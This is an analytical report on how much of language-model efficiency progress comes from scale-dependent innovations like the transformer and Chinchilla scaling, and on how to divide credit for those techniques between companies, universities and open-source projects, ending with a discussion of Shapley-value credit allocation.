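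### Rebuilding the historical total

Gundlach and colleagues extended the fitted curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a leading training run in 2023. An LSTM would have needed about 3,360 times as much compute to match a modern model trained at that scale.

| Change | Gain at the 2023 budget | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan scaling | 352× | 5.86 | 72% |
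| Kaplan to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.31 | 16% |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6× | 0.96 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 8.12 | 100% |

The factors are rounded, so their product differs slightly from 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes account for (5.86 + 1.31) / 8.12, or 88%, of the total. Gundlach and colleagues reported a total of 6,930× and a share close to 90% in an earlier version, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, so the revision roughly halved the total but barely changed the share.

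Ho and colleagues' estimate of 22,000× is about 6.5 times Gundlach and colleagues' 3,360×. The disagreement is larger than that ratio, because the 22,000× covers 2014 to 2023, while the 3,360× covers the 11 years from 2012 to 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' total is equivalent to 2.1× per year, while Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time is equivalent to about 2.8× per year. Over 11 years, that halving time would give a gain of more than 90,000×.

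Better data could explain part of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues left datasets and tokenisers out of the reconstruction because their effects are hard to compare using loss. Multiplying 3,360× by their estimates for these, 3× and 1.6×, gives about 16,000× and lowers the share of the two scale-dependent changes from 88% to 74%. If data contributed as much as the 12× in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, the share would be even lower, although that experiment covers different years and uses benchmark scores.

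The reconstruction also excludes post-training. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The 88% is therefore a share of the pretraining gains they could reconstruct, and the corresponding share of all progress in language models is unknown.

### How far the curves can be extended

All the training runs used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the largest LSTM runs used around 10¹⁷. Anson Ho of Epoch AI called an earlier version's extrapolation to 10²³ FLOP heroic. Ho found the case for scale-dependence plausible but did not want to rely too heavily on one paper.

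Small errors in the exponents produce very large errors in the total when extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues raised and lowered the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%. With the predictions at 10¹⁶ FLOP held fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. With the coefficient A held fixed instead, it ranged from 17× to 2.16 million×, though this also changes the predictions within the range they measured. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the total in every case.

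Whether a gain counts as constant or scale-dependent is partly a matter of judgement. Gundlach and colleagues treat the exponents of the Retro and modern transformers, 0.089 and 0.093, as practically the same. If these values are exact, the modern transformer's advantage over the Retro one roughly doubles between 10¹⁵ and 10²² FLOP.

The total also depends on the compute budget chosen. The 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP comes from a trend line through notable models, and the largest runs used far more. Chinchilla, released in 2022, used about 45 times as much. At Chinchilla's budget, the fitted curves would give a total roughly four times higher, which would close most of the gap with the 22,000× figure.

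A difference in exponents can also result from poor tuning. Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the best new optimisers over AdamW shrank from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported a steady advantage of about 1.4× for three such optimisers in models with 0.19 billion to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers used formulas to adjust the learning rate and other settings as models grew, and the advantage quickly disappeared when the adjustment was wrong.

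The two studies also trained on different amounts of data per parameter, so tuning may not explain the whole disagreement. But small tuning mistakes can greatly change these measurements. Qiu and colleagues calculate that if loss falls in proportion to C^−0.05, where C is compute, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to roughly a 2%/0.05 = 40% difference in compute.

The LSTM results are especially vulnerable to this problem. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that more extensive tuning might improve how LSTMs scale. They also tested a two-layer LSTM, which performed worse than the one-layer version at every size.

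A better recurrent network may not have this disadvantage. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM, in 672 training runs. xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at equal compute, from 2.8 × 10¹⁸ to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The comparison used sequences of 8,192 tokens, while Gundlach and colleagues used only 128. Longer sequences help xLSTM because the compute used by a transformer's attention grows with the square of the sequence length.

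The xLSTM result shows that the 352× figure measures the gap between two particular designs, and improving recurrent networks might have closed part of that gap. It does not show that the LSTMs of 2012 scaled well, because xLSTM includes many later ideas, some of them from transformers.

Other evidence suggests that 88% is too low. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts models have a constant gain of at most 2×. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the gain rises with compute, and predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that activates about 3% of its parameters at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites this result and another estimate of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and argues that mixture-of-experts models are a third major scale-dependent innovation. Gundlach and colleagues respond that the better ways of scaling the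 number of experts came after the period they studied.

### The same history against two baselines

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which older method serves as the baseline. Suppose method B replaced method A some time ago, and nobody has invented anything since. Developers train B with more compute every year, and B's advantage over A grows with the size of the run.

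| Baseline | 2018, with 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2020, with 10²⁰ FLOP | 2022, with 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over method A | 10× | 100× | 1,000× |
| Gain over method B | 1× | 1× | 1× |

Efficiency rises by a factor of about 3.2 every year when measured against A, but stays flat when measured against B. Both rows are correct, but a researcher who saw only the first might conclude that developers were making new discoveries every year.

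Gundlach and colleagues give a real example, using a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The gain grows by about 63% per year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2× when measured against ordinary transformers.

Trend studies usually avoid this complication by assuming that a given improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could instead change how much capability each increase in compute brings, but leave the question to future work.

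Forethought used numbers from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to estimate how much of the gain depended on growth in compute. The total gain up to 2025 was about 21,400× with the actual growth in compute, but 155× with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about half as much on a logarithmic scale. The other half appeared only because developers did larger training runs.

### A second test with small GPT-2 models

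*Rethinking LLM Advancement*, a University of Chicago paper, tested whether compute-dependent innovations behave differently from compute-independent ones, which help at every scale. It tried five methods on scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. The researchers trained each version for 50,000 steps and counted how many steps it took to match the final loss of a baseline without the method.

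| Method | Category | Gain, 50 million parameters | Gain, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encodings | Independent | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention | Independent | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three of the above | Independent | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52× | 0.96× |

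Multi-query attention saves memory by sharing some calculations within each layer, and sparse attention limits each token to attending to only some of the earlier ones. Both made training less efficient in the smaller model and came close to the baseline in the larger one. The team sees this as support for their categories.

However, the evidence is weak. Neither compute-dependent method produced a gain at either size, and the supposedly compute-independent gains shrank as the model grew. All the methods moved closer to 1×, which could mean that they mattered less in the larger model. The published numbers are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the baseline within the same number of steps, so by the paper's definition their gains should be at least 1×.

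Innovations combine differently in these experiments. Multiplying the individual gains from the three independent methods gives 3.65× in the smaller model and 1.92× in the larger one, only slightly above the measured combined gains of 3.48× and 1.80×. Overlap therefore seems to depend on which methods are involved, so no single discount can correct for it.

The team bases its case for large compute-dependent gains mainly on earlier publications. It estimates the gain from the transformer at 20× to 50×, using the training costs of translation models in the 2017 paper that introduced it. For mixture-of-experts models, it estimates 7× to 11×. The 11× figure comes from comparing the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, so it also includes differences in chips, data and other methods.

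In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a co-author's account of the work, Josephson (2025) guesses that compute-dependent innovations produced perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. On a logarithmic scale, the paper's estimates give 86% to 89%, close to the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues, but the two studies count different innovations. The Chicago team counts sparse attention and mixture-of-experts models as compute-dependent and leaves out Chinchilla scaling.

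### What unequal gains mean for counting contributors

Suppose an analyst lists six innovations from Gundlach and colleagues' study: the transformer, Chinchilla scaling, and the four later changes that they reversed in the Retro model. Whoever introduced the four later changes gets 67% of the credit if every innovation counts equally, but at most 12% if each is weighted by its logarithmic gain at the 2023 budget. The transformer alone gets 72% under that weighting. Counting innovations equally can therefore give a misleading split between companies, universities and open-source projects, even if every innovation is attributed correctly.

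Weighting makes the result depend heavily on a few cases. If the analyst assigns the transformer to the wrong source, almost three quarters of the total is credited to that source by mistake. The transformer also combined several ideas, some of which predated it, but Gundlach and colleagues measured it as a single step. Their experiments therefore cannot show how much of the 352× belongs to each idea or to the people who first proposed it.

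Each innovation's share of the gain is less certain for small models. At a loss of 5.3, the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer accounts for 86% of the logarithmic gain over LSTMs in the fitted curves, but only 44% in a comparison of individual training runs. Later changes account for the rest. The transformer's dominance is clearest at large scale, but nobody has run the experiment at that scale.

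When a gain grows with scale, it is also unclear who should get credit for the growth after the invention. The inventors of the transformer made the later savings possible, but the savings grew because companies paid for much larger training runs. An analyst could credit the inventors with all of the 352×, or credit them only with the gain at the scale they tested and attribute the rest to investment in compute. Experiments can measure the gain at each scale, but the choice between these rules depends on what the analyst counts as a contribution.

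## Tracing innovations to the organisations that introduced them

Another way to divide the credit is to list the techniques in leading models, find the paper that introduced each, and count how many came from companies and how many from universities. The best data for this is Barnett's table of 36 pretraining techniques in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Companies introduced 29 of them and academic groups seven. The table has no category for open-source projects, and counting techniques gives a minor improvement the same weight as the transformer.

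### How to trace a technique

The method has four steps:

1. Choose models whose developers have described how they trained them, and list the techniques they used.
2. Find the earliest paper that introduced each technique, usually by following the citations in the developers' report.
3. Record where the paper's authors worked when they published it.
4. Add up the techniques for each organisation or sector. Each technique can count once, or once for every model that uses it.

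Llama 3 uses the normalisation method RMSNorm. Two academic researchers introduced it in a 2019 paper, so it counts as one academic innovation. Most cases are harder to attribute, because several papers may have introduced similar ideas or a paper's authors may have worked in different sectors.

### The first dataset: 26 innovations with company authors

*Who is leading in AI?* (Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen, 2023) presents the first dataset of this kind for language models. The researchers took the techniques from a published survey of the field and checked which of them appeared in the ten publicly documented models that had used the most training compute as of June 2023. They left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, which probably used more compute than most of the ten, because OpenAI and Google had published too little about their methods.

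The results cover 26 innovations, including some for post-training and prompting. Google introduced 14 of them, OpenAI five and Meta three. Counting each innovation once for every model that used it gives 55 adoptions for Google, 19 for OpenAI and 13 for Meta. Google's figures exclude DeepMind, which was a largely independent subsidiary until 2023. Each of the three companies averaged about four adoptions per innovation, so the two ways of counting give nearly the same ranking.

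These figures can't show how much came from universities. Cottier and colleagues wanted to compare companies, so they left out every innovation whose authors were all academics, including the Adam optimiser. All 26 innovations they kept therefore have at least one company author. Layer normalisation counts for Google, although two of its three authors worked at the University of Toronto and the third, Geoffrey Hinton, worked at both Toronto and Google.

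The full dataset, Epoch's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023), includes the academic innovations, with one sheet for origins and another for adoptions. Anyone could use it to calculate a split between industry and academia, but Cottier and colleagues didn't publish one. Such a split would describe the models of early 2023 and depend on how the analyst treated papers with authors from both sectors.

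The count also depends on what qualifies as a separate innovation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer accounts for three of Google's 14 entries: the general architecture, its encoder-decoder form and its original position encodings. A 2018 Google paper accounts for two more. Cottier and colleagues also included the use of prompts with worked examples, though they considered its inclusion debatable. Without that entry, OpenAI would have fewer adoptions than Meta.

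Some innovations have no clear origin. One is pre-normalisation, which moves a stabilising step to the start of each layer. Cottier and colleagues credited it to a Meta paper, the earliest they could find that used it in a transformer. Nvidia's researchers had instead cited OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT, and the GPT-2 paper cited earlier work on image recognition. The credit could go to Meta, OpenAI or Google, depending on which citations an analyst follows. Cottier and colleagues left out weight decay, a standard way to keep parameters small, because its history goes back at least to a 1943 mathematics paper.

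### Barnett's 36 innovations

Barnett's list does include academic work. It covers techniques that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, including those from earlier models they built on, and work they cited as the inspiration for their own changes. Barnett labelled each entry "industry" or "academic" but didn't publish totals by sector, so the figures of 29 and seven come from counting the table's rows.

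| Academic innovation | Year | Purpose | Used in | Compute for the original experiments (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warp specialisation | 2014 | Divides work among groups of threads on a chip | DeepSeek-V3 | Negligible |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2015 | Splits text into tokens | Both | 9.0 × 10¹⁸ |
| AdamW | 2017 | Adjusts the parameters during training | Both | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| RMSNorm | 2019 | Keeps internal values in a stable range | Llama 3 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
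| FlashAttention | 2022 | Computes attention with less memory and time | Llama 3 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Context parallelism | 2023 | Spreads long texts across many chips | Llama 3 | 9.7 × 10²⁰ |
| Annealing on high-quality data | 2024 | Ends training on better text | Llama 3 | 1.3 × 10²³ |

Academic groups introduced six of the 24 techniques listed for Llama 3 and three of the 17 listed for DeepSeek-V3. They introduced two of the four techniques for data and tokenisation, but only one of the nine for training across many chips. Companies own most of the large clusters where these techniques are useful, so their engineers are the first to face the problems they solve.

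Several of Barnett's labels are debatable. For example, Barnett classifies LLM.int8(), a method for running large models with 8-bit numbers, as industry work. Its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who did most of the research while visiting Facebook's AI laboratory. Another author worked at Hugging Face, and developers could use the method through a public software library. A company, a university and an open-source project could therefore each claim credit for it.

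Barnett labels annealing on high-quality data as academic, but the paper behind the technique had many authors, including staff from Apple and the Toyota Research Institute. The paper also launched DataComp-LM, a public competition to build better training datasets, so the technique could equally be credited to an open-source project.

Barnett's table omits at least one open-source contribution, YaRN, a method DeepSeek-V3's developers used to extend the length of text the model can process. YaRN came from members of Nous Research and EleutherAI, two groups that grew out of online open-source communities. Neither dataset covers Muon, an optimiser that its inventors first described in public code and a blog post. Analysts who look only for first papers will tend to miss work released this way.

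### How much the rules change the split

Different rules for counting Barnett's entries give different academic shares:

| Entries counted | Companies | Academic groups | Academic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 36 | 29 | 7 | 19% |
| LLM.int8() moved to academic | 28 | 8 | 22% |
| DeepSeek's own five techniques left out | 24 | 7 | 23% |
| Mathematically equivalent techniques left out | 19 | 4 | 17% |
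| Introduced before 2020 | 6 | 4 | 40% |
| Introduced from 2020 to 2024 | 23 | 3 | 12% |

DeepSeek introduced five of the 17 techniques listed for DeepSeek-V3. Developers are more likely to cite work from their own organisation, and Barnett warns that this probably exaggerates China's share of the innovations. It also exaggerates the commercial share, because university groups seldom train leading models and so have little opportunity to cite their own work. Two of DeepSeek's five entries, fill-in-the-middle training and multi-token prediction, are each listed a second time for an American company's paper.

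The 13 mathematically equivalent techniques, such as FlashAttention and context parallelism, make the same calculation faster or easier to spread across chips. They include three of the seven academic innovations. Leaving them out brings the count closer to the definition of algorithmic progress used in trend studies.

The largest difference is between periods. Academic groups introduced four of the ten techniques from before 2020 but only three of the 26 since then. This fits the common view that leading research has moved into companies, although the early group is very small. The comparison may exaggerate the change, because developers cite their own recent work and an academic idea from 2023 may not have had time to reach a large commercial model.

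None of these rules weights innovations by how much each one helped. Barnett suggests that future researchers estimate a compute-equivalent gain for every entry. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, most of the gain came from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, both introduced by companies. Weighting would therefore probably lower the academic share of progress in model design. It could raise the academic share of progress from data, where half of the few entries are academic.

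### What academic groups can still afford

Among the experiments in Barnett's table that needed more than negligible compute, compute use grew by a factor of 2.53 per year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38), and hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 per year. Performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 per year, so researchers must have been using more expensive hardware as well as benefiting from cheaper chips.

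Barnett found that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more hardware than eight Nvidia H100 chips, which fit in a single server. A limit equal to the compute used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half of them. Barnett was studying whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by restricting compute, and concluded that restrictions alone probably wouldn't slow it dramatically. The figures also suggest that a university group with one good server could have developed many of these innovations.

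The hardware result is less encouraging than it looks because only 23 of the 36 entries have a hardware figure. Fourteen of these fit within about eight H100s, which is 61% of the entries with a figure but only 39% of the whole list. The 13 entries without a figure include most of the largest experiments, such as those behind Chinchilla scaling and DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design. Barnett notes that companies may not want to reveal what hardware they have.

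Recent methods also took far more compute. Of the eight entries from 2024, seven used more than 6 × 10²² FLOP. A server with eight H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about eight months to run the smallest of those seven sets of experiments. It would take about a year and a half to run the experiments for DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs when it generates text. For six of the seven academic innovations, the experiments would have taken less than four days on the same server.

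The two newest academic entries, context parallelism and annealing, both needed large computing resources. The context parallelism experiments used hardware equivalent to roughly 400 H100s, more than all but one other entry in the table. The paper behind annealing used more compute than Hoffmann and colleagues' work on Chinchilla. Few university groups could have repeated either study with their own equipment. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, but they suggest that academics increasingly need a company, a public computing centre or a large collaboration to show that a training method works.

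If the growth continued to 2028, the median innovation that requires model training would use 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware would equal about 1,000 H100s. That much training would take a month on that hardware at 40% of peak speed, and about ten years on eight H100s. Researchers with less compute would presumably design smaller experiments, so these figures aren't a minimum. Academic groups can still work on methods that they can test with little compute, including faster ways to perform the same calculation, data filtering and small changes to model design, but they will find it harder to discover innovations whose benefits depend on scale.

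### Papers, citations and notable models

Analysts often use simpler statistics to compare universities and companies. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, gives figures for both publications and models. They point in opposite directions:

| Measure | Academia | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI publications, 2024 | 68% | 11% |
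| Innovations in Barnett's table, 2014–2024 | 19% | 81% |
| Notable AI models, 2025 | 1% | 92% |

The publication figures come from about 258,000 papers, excluding those with no known affiliation. Few of these papers are about training language models, and fewer still contain a method that a leading developer later used. Companies can also contribute a great deal without publishing. The 68% therefore shows where researchers write papers, and probably where they try the widest range of ideas, but it is a poor measure of efficiency gains.

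Citations show which papers other researchers found useful. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) compares papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 by the funding they acknowledged. The median paper with industry funding had 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers with no acknowledged funding. The study counts a university paper with a company grant as industry-funded, so the comparison doesn't show which sector's researchers wrote the more highly cited papers.

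Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of industry-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. These percentages are misleading because they are each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. If every paper has 100 citations, a group of 100 papers and a group of 1,000 papers both have an h-index of 100, which is 100% of the first group but only 10% of the second. The calculation therefore gives a smaller group a higher percentage even when its papers are equally well cited, and industry-funded papers were by far the smallest group.

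A single error can also greatly change citation totals. The database that Cottier and colleagues used credited OpenAI with a 2017 reprint of the AlexNet paper, a landmark in image recognition. One of its authors had joined OpenAI by then, but the original work came from the University of Toronto. The reprint had 18,199 citations. The 163 papers that Cottier and colleagues credited to OpenAI had about 20,000 in total, counting only citations from the first few years after publication. They removed the reprint and added 82 papers that the database had not labelled as OpenAI's.

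Companies' publishing policies affect citations too. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 17 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2021 but only six of the top 100 of 2024, while its share of notable models kept rising. Gnewuch and Ruas found that the industry-funded share of conference papers fell from 11% in 2020 to 9% in 2022, and suggest that companies were turning to preprints and their own websites. Companies may only have been publishing less, but an analyst who relied on citations might conclude that they were contributing less to the field.

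Counting notable models shows which organisations trained them, but not which invented their methods. Llama 3 counts as an industry model, although a quarter of the techniques Barnett lists for it came from academic groups. For 2025, Epoch AI classed 87 of 95 notable models as industry, five as collaborations between industry and academia, one as academic and two as other.

The selection criteria favour companies. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* counts a model as notable if it improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, was historically significant or cost more than a million dollars to train. University groups can rarely meet the conditions for users and cost. A model counts as a collaboration only if at least 30% of its authors come from each sector, so smaller academic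 contributions are left out of the totals. For example, Tsinghua University helped to develop four notable models in 2025, but the academic category contains just one model.

The data also provides little information about open-source work. In June 2026, Our World in Data listed "Research Collective" and "Non-profit" among the possible types of developer, but by November it was combining types with fewer than 20 notable models under "Other". Both versions classify by employer, so neither would identify an open-source project run by a company's employees.

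Blankvoort (2025), in *The role of Big Tech in open-source AI*, found that academic groups had made nearly a third of the models in the European Open Source AI Index, which assesses how open each model is. Among the newest models, they were well behind other developers. Their overall share is much higher than the 1% in the other list largely because the index requires some degree of openness, while the other list favours scale, popularity and performance.

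### What the records leave out

Tracing techniques to papers gives better evidence of where they came from than any of these statistics, but only for models with published methods. Barnett could not include techniques that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind developed and kept private. Most of the missing techniques are presumably commercial, so the true commercial share of the methods in use may be higher than 81%. But closed models also contain academic techniques that outsiders cannot identify, so both the size and the direction of the error are uncertain.

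The problem is growing as companies disclose less. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, according to Stanford HAI, and several leading companies no longer reveal parameter counts or the size of their training datasets. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database, the source of the notable-model figures, depends on what developers make public. An analyst who repeated Barnett's study with today's most capable models would have much less public information to use.

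Both datasets also record only the ideas that developers adopted, not how many each sector tried. Suppose universities test 1,000 ideas and companies adopt 10 of them, while one company tests 100 ideas of its own and adopts 20. The company gets two thirds of the credit, but the universities' 990 failures may have saved it from testing some of the same ideas. Many researchers never publish their failed ideas, and model reports rarely cite the papers about failures that are published.

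Affiliations can also hide researchers' moves between organisations. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that large labs still follow the academic literature and that many researchers move from universities to companies. If a researcher develops an idea during a doctorate but publishes it after joining a company, the idea may appear in the data as purely commercial. Universities also trained many of the people whose later work is credited to industry.

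### Newer evidence from code and model reports

No dataset from 2026 appears to update Barnett's split by sector. The closest is *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, November 2026), a study of open-weight models that traces how developers reuse code and checks what evidence they give for their new techniques. In a widely used public software library from Hugging Face, Türkoğlu found 288 cases in which a core component of one model's code came from another's. Llama was the source in 80 of them, compared with 13 for DeepSeek-V3, 12 for Qwen3-MoE and 10 for Mistral.

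All four of these models come from companies, but the figures are weak evidence of who invented the components. Llama's code contains RMSNorm from academic researchers, SwiGLU from Google and rotary position encodings from a Chinese company. Anyone who copies a component from Llama may be using all three, but only Meta would get credit in a count of copied code. Reuse also rose partly because, in about 2024, the library's maintainers began writing new models as edits of existing ones.

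Türkoğlu also took a random sample of 40 reports on open-weight models and found 73 claims of a new architectural or training technique. Only 19 came with a controlled comparison, in which the developers trained the model with and without the technique and kept its size, data and number of tokens the same. Another 20 came with a comparison that changed other things too, and 34 had no comparison. Two language models coded the reports and a third settled their disagreements. No human checked their coding, so the exact numbers may change.

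An analyst who relies on developers' descriptions to count innovations will give credit for techniques that may not have helped. Türkoğlu cites an earlier study that tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared codebase and found that most brought no improvement there. Adoption by other developers is better evidence than the inventor's own claim, but even a successful model can contain changes that contributed nothing to its performance.

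## How credit for a joint or cumulative invention can be divided

Crediting a technique to the organisation behind its first paper works well enough for a small, self-contained method such as RMSNorm, but badly for the transformer, which Google's researchers built around an idea from a university group. Because the transformer accounts for 72% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct, the same measurements can give an academic share of zero or of more than a third, depending on the rule for dividing joint work.

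### Six candidate rules

| Rule | Who gets the credit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First publication | The organisation behind the earliest paper | Ignores later work that made the idea useful |
| Fractional authorship | The authors' organisations, usually in equal parts | Treats unequal contributions as equal |
| Adoption count | Organisations whose techniques appear in the most models | Counts minor and major techniques equally |
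| Weighting by compute-equivalent gain | Organisations whose techniques save the most compute | Depends on the baseline and scale, and doesn't divide joint work |
| Shapley value | Each contributor, according to what it adds on average | Requires a value for every combination of contributors |
| Counterfactual delay | Sources without which the idea would have come much later | Depends on a history that nobody can observe |

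An analyst can combine these rules, for example by weighting inventions by their gains and then using another rule to divide the credit for each one.

Who gets credit under a first-publication rule also depends on where the analyst looks. Cottier and colleagues credited the earliest paper they could reach by following citations from a survey or from papers on the largest models. Anyone who had the same idea earlier but wasn't cited in that chain got no credit.

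When several companies shared a paper, Cottier and colleagues credited each company with all of the paper's citations, so the companies' totals can add up to more than the actual number of citations. Fractional counting avoids this by dividing a single unit of credit, though not always equally. *Counting methods introduced into the bibliometric research literature 1970-2018* (2020) describes a rule that gives the senior author twice as much credit as each of the other authors. Under the method that Shen and Barabási (2014) proposed in *Collective credit allocation in science*, an author gets more credit if researchers who cite the joint paper also cite that author's other work. All of these rules divide credit only among the people named on one paper, so the earlier work it built on gets none.

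### From attention to the transformer

Early neural translation systems compressed a whole sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that, which worked badly for long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, removed this bottleneck with a mechanism now called attention. For each word of the translation, the model scores every position in the source sentence, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and calculates a weighted average:

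c_i = Σ_j α_ij h_j

Here h_j represents the source sentence around word j, α_ij is the weight on that word when the model produces word i of the translation, and c_i is the resulting average. In models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures similarity to human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8.

The paper lists Bahdanau at Jacobs University Bremen, and Cho and Bengio at the Université de Montréal. It also cites a precursor, a similar method that Alex Graves used in 2013 to generate handwriting. Graves's method could only move its focus forward through the text, which is a severe limitation in translation because languages order words differently.

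By 2017 attention was common, but researchers nearly always attached it to a recurrent network, which processes text one step at a time. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network, so their model could process all positions in a training text in parallel. Much of the design already existed. Apart from a scaling factor, their attention function was one of the two in common use, and other researchers had already applied attention within a single text. Their main additions were a translation model without recurrence or convolution, and layers that run several attention operations side by side.

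The two papers therefore contributed different things. In an email quoted in Turing Post's *What Is the Attention Mechanism?*, Bahdanau admits he did not foresee that attention could become a model's core operation.

### A worked split

The following split is an illustrative calculation from Gundlach and colleagues' figures, not a published result.

1. The total reconstructed gain is 3,360×, and its natural logarithm is 8.12.
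2. The transformer's gain of 352× contributes 5.86 of this, and Chinchilla scaling's 3.7× contributes 1.31. If Google gets all the credit for the transformer and DeepMind all the credit for Chinchilla, companies get 7.17/8.12, or 88%. This is a minimum, because the other 12% is left unassigned.
3. Now suppose that half of the transformer's logarithmic gain belongs to the attention mechanism, and so to Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's universities. Academic groups then get 2.93/8.12, or 36%, and the companies' minimum falls to 52%.

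Halving a gain on a logarithmic scale means taking the square root of the factor, so the third step credits attention and the rest of the transformer with about 19× each.

The new rule for dividing credit raises the academic share by 36 percentage points between the second and third steps, with no change in the measurements. By comparison, the combined share of the transformer and Chinchilla scaling moved by only about two points when Gundlach and colleagues revised their study, and it falls by 14 points when better data and tokenisers are included. More precise experiments would improve the estimate of 352× but would not show how to divide the credit between Google and Montreal.

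### Changes of employer and outside funding

Dividing the credit by authors' affiliations gives another result. Vaswani and colleagues list one of their eight authors, Aidan Gomez, at the University of Toronto, but note in a footnote that he did the work at Google Brain. If each author's listed organisation gets an equal share, Toronto receives an eighth of the credit for the transformer, or 9% of the total reconstructed gain. If the analyst goes by where the authors did the work, Toronto receives nothing. Place of work is the better guide to who paid for the research, but it gives universities no credit for training the researchers.

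A footnote in "Attention Is All You Need" describes what each author did. Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, Noam Shazeer proposed scaled dot-product attention, and Aidan Gomez and Łukasz Kaiser worked on the software. The authors nonetheless declare that they contributed equally and are listed in random order, so dividing credit by name order would be meaningless.

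Bahdanau's affiliation is also misleading. According to Bahdanau's slides for a 2015 talk, the attention work took place during an internship in Montreal, not in Bremen. Correcting this would change a count by country or university, but not one by sector.

Credit is harder to divide by funder. Bahdanau and colleagues thank several Canadian research funders and computing organisations, and Bahdanau also thanks a company, Planet Intelligent Systems GmbH. A count by funder would therefore classify this academic work as partly commercial. The paper gives no amounts, so any split between the funders would be a guess. An analyst can avoid the problem by recording employer and funder separately.

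### When an equal split is justified

Giving half of the credit to attention is easier to defend if neither contribution would have been worth much without the other. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, makes this precise. It imagines the contributors joining one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each the average of what it adds on joining:

φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

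The sum covers every group S that does not include contributor i. There are n contributors, and v(S) is the value that group S can produce. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S have joined before i, and the second is the value i adds to S.

With only two contributors, attention (A) and the rest of the transformer's design (T), there are two orders. Attention's credit is:

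φ_A = ½ · v(A) + ½ · [v(A and T) − v(T)]

The two together are worth 5.86. If neither is worth anything alone, attention gets ½ · 0 + ½ · 5.86 = 2.93, which is the equal split in the worked example. But attention did improve recurrent networks. If it gave a 4× gain on its own (an invented figure), v(A) would be ln 4, or 1.39. Attention would then get 3.62, or 62% of the credit for the transformer, and the academic share of the total would be 45%.

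Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, set out the four conditions that lead to this formula:

- Contributors' shares add up to the total value.
- A contributor who adds nothing gets nothing.
- Contributors who add the same amount in every situation get the same credit.
- The credit for two results taken together is the sum of the credit for each.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four, but it ignores who came first, which can be unfair to early inventors. In *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time*, Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues (2018) object that it penalises older algorithms that advanced the field and were later outperformed, and they introduce a temporal version to address this. If an old algorithm scores 10 and its replacement scores 12, the ordinary Shapley value gives them 5 and 7, although the old one brought the field from 0 to 10. If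 contributors can join only in their historical order, the shares are 10 and 2.

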